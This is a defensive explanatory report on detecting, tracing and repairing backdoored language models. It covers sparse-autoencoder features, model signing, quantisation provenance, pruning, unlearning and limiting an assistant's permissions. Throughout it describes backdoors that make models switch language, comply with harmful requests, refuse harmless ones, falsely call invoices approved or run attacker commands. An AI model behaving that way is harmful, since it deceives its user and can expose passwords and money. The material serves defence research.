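*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, notes that a safety filter doesn't have to explain the mechanism behind the danger it flags. Repairing the model does require understanding that mechanism, because the activations that reveal a trigger may not be the ones that produce the payload.

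Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, demonstrated this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of patterns:

h ≈ b + Σ aⱼ dⱼ

Each dⱼ is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and aⱼ is its strength. The largest autoencoders in the study had 131,072 features, but training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero for any given token. Researchers can therefore look for a feature that is active when the trigger is present and inactive otherwise.

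The team studied Gaperon, a family of English and French models with harmless backdoors. One three-word phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue in German. To find features that responded to the triggers, the researchers compared 5,000 triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests and general text. They measured how well each feature detected a trigger by its F1 score:

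F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the feature's activations that occurred on triggered prompts, and R is the share of triggered prompts that activated it. A feature with P = 19% and R = 95% scores only 32%, because it also responds to a lot of other text.

They then tested whether the features controlled the behaviour. They set the best features to zero on triggered prompts to see whether the model would stop switching language. They also added single features to clean prompts to see whether it would start switching. The table gives the best results for one middle layer of the model with 8 billion weights.

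| Where the activations came from | Best F1 | Clean prompts that switched to French | Fall in triggered French | Fall in triggered German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100% | 2% | 2 points | 1 point |
| Feed-forward neurons | 100% | 2% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Residual stream | 100% | 89% | 79 points | 92 points |

All three places had features that detected the triggers perfectly, but only features in the residual stream gave useful control. Earlier work on the French trigger suggests that attention in the early layers combines the trigger's words, the residual stream carries the result forward, and the last layer turns it into French words. By the middle layer, the signal would already be in the residual stream, so removing what one layer's attention adds makes little difference. Removing features after the last layer came too late, and the share of French answers rose slightly,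 from 71% to 77%.

An owner could use any of the perfect features to detect the backdoor, even without knowing whether that feature controlled anything. Deleting the wrong feature to repair the model could make matters worse, because the backdoor would keep working and the owner could no longer use that feature to detect it. The only convincing test of a repair is to give the model the trigger and see whether the payload still appears.

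The German results also show that success in suppressing a behaviour doesn't guarantee success in producing it. Removing features almost eliminated the switch to German, but adding a single feature at this layer never produced German from a clean prompt. Less than 1% of the models' training text was German, which may be why one feature was not enough.

*Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, by Yu, Zhou and colleagues, reports in its abstract that disabling about 3% of a model's attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention, cut attack success by more than 90%. This result and the seemingly contrary one from Antoun and colleagues can both be right, because Antoun and colleagues changed attention in one layer at a time, while disabling chosen heads throughout a model can stop a signal before it reaches the residual stream.

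### Finding the features without the trigger

Antoun and colleagues knew both triggers, which helped them a great deal. In the strongest tests, about 1% of the text used to train the autoencoders contained a trigger. When only 0.02% did, the best reduction at the same layer was 38 points for French and 2 for German. Autoencoders trained on text without triggers still learned features that could make the model write French or German, but the researchers needed triggered prompts to identify the features that carried the backdoor.

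Mahmoud and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by learning from backdoors they had planted themselves. They found five features that changed sharply in at least two of three known backdoors, then tested them on other backdoors. Suppressing one feature cut the success of a backdoor that misjudged the tone of reviews by 96%. Suppressing another completely stopped a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests, but had no effect on the review backdoor. The best result against a backdoor planted by editing weights was a 42% reduction. None of the five reliably suppressed a backdoor that made the model favour one country when the prompt mentioned a certain year.

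A detector trained on the features of a single known backdoor and applied to the others had an average AUC between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model. This is generally better than the yes-or-no probe, but still too low for an automatic filter.

The features may be more useful during training. When the researchers blocked them while training an adapter on poisoned data, the success rate of one backdoor in an 8-billion-weight Qwen model fell from 95% to 3%, but that of another in a small Gemma model fell only from 32% to 29%. An owner who retrains an adapter every week could use this method as a precaution if someone has already published a sparse autoencoder for her base model.

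### What an owner would need

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) compares detection methods by what a defender needs to run them. Anyone can monitor an agent's commands before they run, because this requires no access to the model. In the paper's tests, such a monitor caught every instance of one payload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. The most demanding method is an audit that requires training a clean model by the suspect model's recipe, which a model hub could do but an ordinary user could not.

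Activation-matched fine-tuning is somewhere in between. It needs the suspect model's weights, which the laptop's owner has, and a clean reference model, preferably a closely related one. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama reference for two of their Qwen backdoors, the cosine ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to 0.40, where chance is 0.28. For a weekly adapter, the closest available reference might be the last version that passed an audit. As with subtracting weights, though, the comparison would miss any backdoor the two versions share.

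Computing power is a smaller obstacle for a hub than for an owner. The study's experiments took tens of hours in total on data-centre processors, and the signal usually levelled off after a few thousand training prompts. But training every weight of a 7-billion-weight model in the usual way takes roughly 112 gigabytes of memory, at 16 bytes per weight, which is more than most laptops have.

The owner also needs prompts close to the trigger, as Lelle did when testing adapters for backdoors. A general collection would probably include invoices, but not from one particular supplier, whereas her own mailbox might. She could train the reference on public prompts and then rank her emails to see whether that supplier's invoices stood out from the others, although Haselhorst and colleagues did not test the method on anyone's mail. She would have to keep her emails out of the reference's training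 data, or the reference would learn to copy the backdoor and the difference would disappear.

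## Tracing a model's origin, and replacing or repairing a suspect one

Most of the detectors described so far can give the laptop's owner a warning she can't confirm. If she has good records, she can find out who made each part of her assistant and return to an earlier version without locating the backdoor.

### What a signature proves

A matching hash shows that the owner has the file that the published hash was computed from, but an intruder on a hub could replace both the file and the hash. To guard against this, the publisher can sign the hash with a secret key, which creates a digital signature that anyone can check with the matching public key. Nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature.

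A model usually comes as several files, so the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends signing a manifest, a list of every file's hash. The owner's software checks the signature and recomputes the hashes from the files on her disk. The check fails if any hash differs from the one in the manifest. If the manifest includes the chat template, the check also detects changes to it. The coalition, an industry group, advises publishers to sign as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between training and release.

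A publisher can also sign a statement about how it made a model or how the model scored on a test. A valid signature identifies the signer or, strictly speaking, the key used. It does not show that the statement is true or that the model is free of poisoning.

The coalition's remedy for false statements is to stop trusting whoever signed them. This gives a well-known company a reason to be careful, but it hardly matters to someone who can open an account under another name, as the uploader of the password-stealing program did within hours.

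Stolen keys are another weakness. Sigstore, a free signing service, reduces this risk by issuing temporary keys tied to a person's login and recording their use in a public log (*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, 2026). The Open Source Security Foundation's format for signing models works with Sigstore or with a company's own keys (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, 2025).

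### How many publishers sign

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Google's Kaggle hub that signs models automatically during upload. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced a free tool that signs or checks a model with one command.

Signing was extremely rare on Hugging Face when researchers last made a broad count. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined 2.02 million changes that users made to 100,000 repositories in 2023. Users had signed about 1,240 of these changes, and only 296 of the signatures were valid. This count predates the new model-signing format, so the share of signed changes may have risen.

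The same study suggests that a hub could make signatures both common and valid by signing every upload automatically. Maven Central, a library of Java software, requires signatures, and 97.1% of its files had one, but more than a quarter of those signatures failed the researchers' checks. On Docker Hub, where a dedicated tool creates the signatures, every signature was valid but only 1% of items had one. Even with automatic signing, a signature on an upload from a stolen account would look genuine.

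### Where the chain breaks

Suppose every party in the laptop example behaves well. A company publishes a model, a volunteer quantises it, another user publishes an adapter for business correspondence, and the owner combines them and retrains the adapter on her mail.

| Step | What the owner can check | Where the chain breaks |
|---|---|---|
| The company releases the base model | The company's signature, if there is one | The signature reveals nothing about poisoned training data |
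| A volunteer converts the model to a 16-bit GGUF file | Whether repeating the conversion gives the same file | The volunteer may not name the converter's version |
| The volunteer quantises it to 4 bits | Whether repeating the quantisation gives the same file | The volunteer rarely records enough to repeat it |
| Another user publishes an adapter | The uploader's signature and stated training data | Both are often missing, and the statement may be false |
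| The owner retrains the adapter each week | Her own saved mail and earlier adapters | She may not have kept them |

The third step matters to many people. Hugging Face (2026) reports that individuals and small groups who quantise and redistribute models now have considerable influence over what typical users can run. The original developer's signature covers only the original files, and the volunteer's signature would not show that the 4-bit file was made from those files.

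To establish that connection, someone has to quantise the original again and compare the hashes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found that none recorded everything an outsider would need to do this. By contrast, independent rebuilds exactly reproduce more than 96% of packages in the Linux system Debian.

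The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of the 198 repositories. None of the repositories had a full record of the software build that did the quantising, which GGUF has no standard field for. Nineteen descriptions included the software version, but none included the compiler or processor type.

These details matter because computers round numbers differently. A program that calculates 1.23 × 1.11 − 1.36 with three significant digits gets 1.37 − 1.36 = 0.01 if it rounds after the multiplication. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 1.3653 − 1.36 = 0.0053. Quantisation software makes many such calculations when it chooses the scale for each block of weights, so two computers can produce different files even if nobody has tampered with either.

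Liu and Tsai also tried to reproduce eight quantised Qwen files from one volunteer. Using only the files' descriptions, they reproduced one. They then copied the format used for each part of the model from the published file, and matched seven of the eight on standard PC processors. A single compiler setting largely removed the differences between processors, and perplexity changed only from 10.744 to 10.750. The setting was not the default as of September 2026.

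Calibration was harder to repeat. The software had used a sample of text to measure which weights matter most. When Liu and Tsai recalculated the 186 sets of measurements from that text, none matched the originals. Using the recalculated measurements changed 141 of the model's 335 tables of weights. A volunteer therefore has to publish the calibration file itself.

The owner can't safely accept a near match. Two builds of one model differed in 0.22% of their weights without any tampering, and about two million small, randomly placed edits could go undetected among differences of this kind. In two of three tests, careful edits to the numbers representing a single token changed the model's answer without triggering any of the statistical checks.

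Checking a random sample of the file is no substitute either, because it can easily miss a small change, just as random tests rarely hit a rare trigger. A model with 8 billion weights has about 31 million blocks of 256 weights. If an attacker has altered 100 of those blocks, a checker needs to rebuild about 940,000 for a 95% chance of finding one.

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantises a model should sign a list of all inputs, so that independent volunteers can rebuild the file and post their results in a public log. The owner would only have to look up the result. This would expose a dishonest volunteer, but not a poisoned original. Backdoors that quantisation activates would pass this check, because an honest rebuild reproduces them exactly.

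### Bills of materials and build records

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a product. For a model, it should name the base model, datasets, licence and software. Its main use is to identify which models used a dataset after somebody finds poison in it.

Most lists are too incomplete for that. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated lists from the public information on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and even that was inflated because every model got full marks for basic fields such as the list's format version. Only 39% of the lists named a dataset, and 211 models had a meaningful description. The score also measures only whether a field is filled in, so false entries count as much as true ones.

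A build record describes how a file was made as well as what went into it. In SLSA, a widely used framework for software, the record lists who built the file, the instructions, settings and environment used, and hashes of the inputs. Liu and Tsai point out that SLSA allows for the details missing from quantised models but doesn't require them.

### Hardware attestation and proofs of training

A build record is reliable only if the person who writes it is honest. With hardware attestation, a protected part of a processor signs a statement about which program ran on which inputs. Erfan and colleagues mention several systems of this kind, including AICert, which ties a model to its training settings and the hashes of its datasets. The owner then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the publisher. Attestation can also cover quantisation that runs on graphics processors, where an exact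 rebuild may be impossible. But it doesn't detect poisoned data, because the signed statement only confirms which dataset the program used.

Proofs of training are meant to give the same assurance without special hardware. In one approach, the developer publishes hashes of the training data in advance and saves checkpoints during training. A checker then repeats some of the steps between checkpoints and compares the results. Random checks are weak here too. If the developer secretly used other data in 20 of 100,000 steps, a checker who repeated 1,000 steps at random would have only an 18% chance of noticing. The comparison is also complicated by rounding differences, since a repeated step may not match exactly.

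In another approach, the developer produces a cryptographic proof that every training step was carried out correctly, which anyone can check quickly without seeing the data. The proof takes far more computing to produce than the training does, so this approach is not yet practical for large language models. Neither approach would reveal 250 poisoned documents that were in the declared dataset from the start.

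### Testing whether one model descends from another

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) covers 1,922,385 Hugging Face models, of which only 29.6% name a base model. A statistical test can sometimes identify the base or expose a false claim about it. Models trained separately start from different random weights, so their final weights should be nearly unrelated, while a fine-tuned model's weights stay close to those of its base. The simplest test treats a weight matrix from each model as a long list of numbers and compares the two lists using the same similarity score that memory databases use to find relevant notes.

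If two unrelated matrices behave like random numbers centred on zero, their similarity is typically about 1/√n, where n is the number of entries in each. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, that is about 0.0002. If fine-tuning changes a matrix by 2% of its size, its similarity to the original is still about 0.9998. The gap is so large that rounding the weights to 4 bits would not hide it.

Shuffling a model's neurons defeats this test and other weight comparisons unless the tester can undo the shuffle. The test also misses models trained on another model's answers, because such training can pass on behaviour without copying weights.

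A positive result shows that two models are related, but not which came first or whether either is safe. A backdoored fine-tune can be as close to its base as a clean one. Knowing the base is still useful because an auditor can then subtract one model from the other.

### What official bodies ask for

Two official guides, both voluntary, recommend many of these records. NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) advises developers to track where training data comes from and check it for signs of poisoning. *AI Data Security* (2025), from US, British, Australian and New Zealand security agencies, recommends hashes and digital signatures for datasets.

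The EU AI Act is binding, but its duties take effect in stages over several years. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning and tampering with pretrained components. High-risk uses include hiring and credit decisions, so an assistant that drafts a small firm's mail would not normally count as high-risk.

Companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU must also publish a summary of their training content, even for most open models. The summary doesn't list every document, so it would not reveal a few hundred poisoned pages. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, somebody who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used for the original training. Quantising a model or training an adapter takes far less, so these duties mostly don't apply to the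 volunteers who do this work between the original developer and the user.

### After a warning, with good records

The owner should first disconnect the assistant from her mailbox and the internet, and change any passwords it could read. A triggered command may already have copied the passwords, and replacing the model won't undo that. She should also keep the suspect files and the answer that worried her, in case an expert can examine them.

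She can then test the parts separately. If the bad answer persists with an empty memory store and no adapter, the likely source is the base model, its quantised version or the chat template. If it disappears when she removes only the adapter, the adapter is the most likely source.

Suppose a user has a year of weekly adapters, each trained from the one before, and a prompt that reliably produces the bad answer. She can test the adapter from the middle of the year, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. If the behaviour persisted once it appeared, six tests are enough to find the first bad week among 52, because 2⁶ = 64. She can then search that week's mail for the cause, remove it and retrain from the last good adapter.

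If she has time, retraining from scratch on checked mail is safer, because an older adapter may contain a weak version of the backdoor that her prompt doesn't reveal. If she suspects the base model, she needs one from another publisher and a new adapter, since an adapter works only with the model it was trained for. She may also have to restore the assistant's notes, as described earlier.

Good records also make weak detectors more useful, because they let the owner rebuild a suspect model. If retraining takes only an evening, she can reasonably act on a warning that is probably wrong. She will want much stronger evidence before discarding the only copy of a model she can't rebuild.

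### Pruning

An owner with only a merged, quantised file and none of her old training data could still start again with a documented model, but she would lose everything the old model had learned. If that loss is too great, she can try to repair the old model.

Pruning removes or weakens the neurons that seem to cause a backdoor's behavior. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, July 2026) tests a method called DeCNIP on backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. DeCNIP first searches for a short string that makes the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones. The strings it finds usually look like gibberish, but they work about as well as the real triggers.

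DeCNIP then compares each neuron's average response to harmful requests with the string, A₁, and its average response to ordinary and harmful requests without it, A₀. It mainly looks for neurons where

A₁ − A₀ > η and (A₁ − A₀) / A₀ > λ

and also selects some whose response changes sign. The thresholds η and λ vary from model to model. The program multiplies the selected neurons' weights by a small number, which nearly switches them off. This affected about 0.1% of neurons on average.

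The researchers tested four kinds of backdoor in each of five models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The table shows average attack success rates, with the DeCNIP row measured on the attackers' original triggers.

| Defence | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 2 | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 81.1% | 30.0% | 67.9% | 64.6% | 65.2% |
| 4-bit quantisation | 70.7% | 55.2% | 12.7% | 55.7% | 67.0% | 52.3% |
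| Ordinary pruning | 20.9% | 37.0% | 25.6% | 32.5% | 33.3% | 29.9% |
| Further safety training | 54.1% | 52.7% | 2.1% | 1.2% | 3.1% | 22.6% |
| DeCNIP | 10.5% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 2.5% |

The average was 2.9% on the strings that DeCNIP itself had found. The repaired models kept about 97% of their performance on tests of conversation, programming and following instructions. The attack success rate fell from 56.5% to 7.3% in a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights.

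Further safety training did almost as well on the Gemma and Qwen models, and it doesn't require searching for a trigger. But it left more than half of the attacks working on both Llama models, and an owner who doesn't know the trigger can't tell how well it worked.

DeCNIP's results also depended on information that an owner would lack, because the researchers accepted a string only if it worked at least 90% as often as the original trigger. Weakening the neurons too much badly damaged the models' abilities. The paper lists a pruning multiplier of 0.01 in its settings but recommends 0.1 elsewhere.

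The method also looks only for strings that stop a model from refusing, and the invoice backdoor involves no refusal. To adapt the search, the owner would have to guess that the backdoor's payload was a false approval.

### Unlearning

Unlearning trains a model to ignore a trigger. It uses texts that contain the trigger but continue normally, so training no longer favors producing the payload. This usually requires knowing the trigger. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) asked whether removing one known backdoor would also remove others.

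In June 2026, researchers reported experiments on six models with 1 to 8 billion weights and up to eight backdoors each. Each backdoor's trigger was made of three rare words. The backdoors switched the language to French or German, made the text positive or negative, changed it to capitals or lower case, or produced the fixed sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". The researchers removed one backdoor at a time with 20 training steps, in which 1% of the texts contained that backdoor's trigger.

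In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the capitalisation backdoors also suppressed the French one. The fixed-sentence backdoors mostly remained after other kinds were removed, with attack success rates still close to 100%. The same amount of training on clean text alone removed none of the backdoors.

The effect also occurred with backdoors introduced earlier in training. In a Gaperon model that acquired French and German backdoors during its original pretraining, removing either one also removed the other.

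To explain these patterns, the researchers measured how much each removal changed every part of the model when it read a given trigger. They compared two removals by

D = Σ |dᵢ − d*ᵢ|

where dᵢ is the change in part i after removing some other backdoor, and d*ᵢ is the change after removing the target itself. Backdoors usually stopped working once D became small enough. This helps explain the results, but an owner couldn't calculate D for an unknown backdoor, because she would need its trigger.

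Bouger and colleagues suggest that a defender could deliberately plant a backdoor and then remove it, hoping that this also removes an attacker's backdoor. During the removal step, scores on three general tests fell by less than one percentage point in five of the six models, and by up to about two points in the smallest Llama. Planting the backdoors could lower scores more. An 8-billion-weight Qwen model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 74.7% to 70.0% during that stage and was still below 70% after the removals. The researchers attribute such losses to the extra training text, not to the backdoors, but an owner who used this defence would also need to do extra training.

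They also note that the similarity of the triggers may explain part of the effect, since a model could have learned to ignore strings of three odd words. The payload that matters most for an assistant with command-line access is a fixed command, which resembles the fixed sentences that survived. The 20 steps used about 84 million tokens, far more than a few thousand emails would contain, and changed all the weights, so for now unlearning is more realistic for a model's publisher than for someone with a laptop.

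### Limiting what the assistant can do

An undetected backdoor can do only what the assistant's permissions allow. Zeng and colleagues advise users to keep passwords, sensitive files and important systems out of an agent's reach unless it needs them. The laptop's owner can decide what access to grant by starting from the tasks she wants done.

| Task | Permission it needs | What a triggered backdoor could still do |
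|---|---|---|
| Sort the mail | Read messages and add labels | Hide or mislabel a message |
| Draft replies | Save drafts, but not send them | Put a false sentence in a draft |
| Keep notes on clients | Write to one folder | Save false notes |
| Summarise invoices | Read invoices, with no access to the bank | Describe an invoice as approved when it isn't |

None of these tasks requires a command line or unrestricted internet access. Without them, the Lazarus payload is only text, because nothing runs the command or downloads the attacker's program. The operating system has to enforce the limits, for example by running the assistant under a separate account that can reach only the mail server. Telling the model not to run commands is much weaker, since a backdoored model may ignore the instruction.

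Zeng and colleagues also recommend recording the agent's commands, file changes and network connections. The owner should store these logs where the assistant can't edit them.

Limiting the assistant's permissions gives less protection against false statements. The assistant has to read invoices to summarise them, and it needs no further access to say falsely that one has been approved. Before paying, the owner should check the approval in her accounting records, which the assistant should not be able to change.
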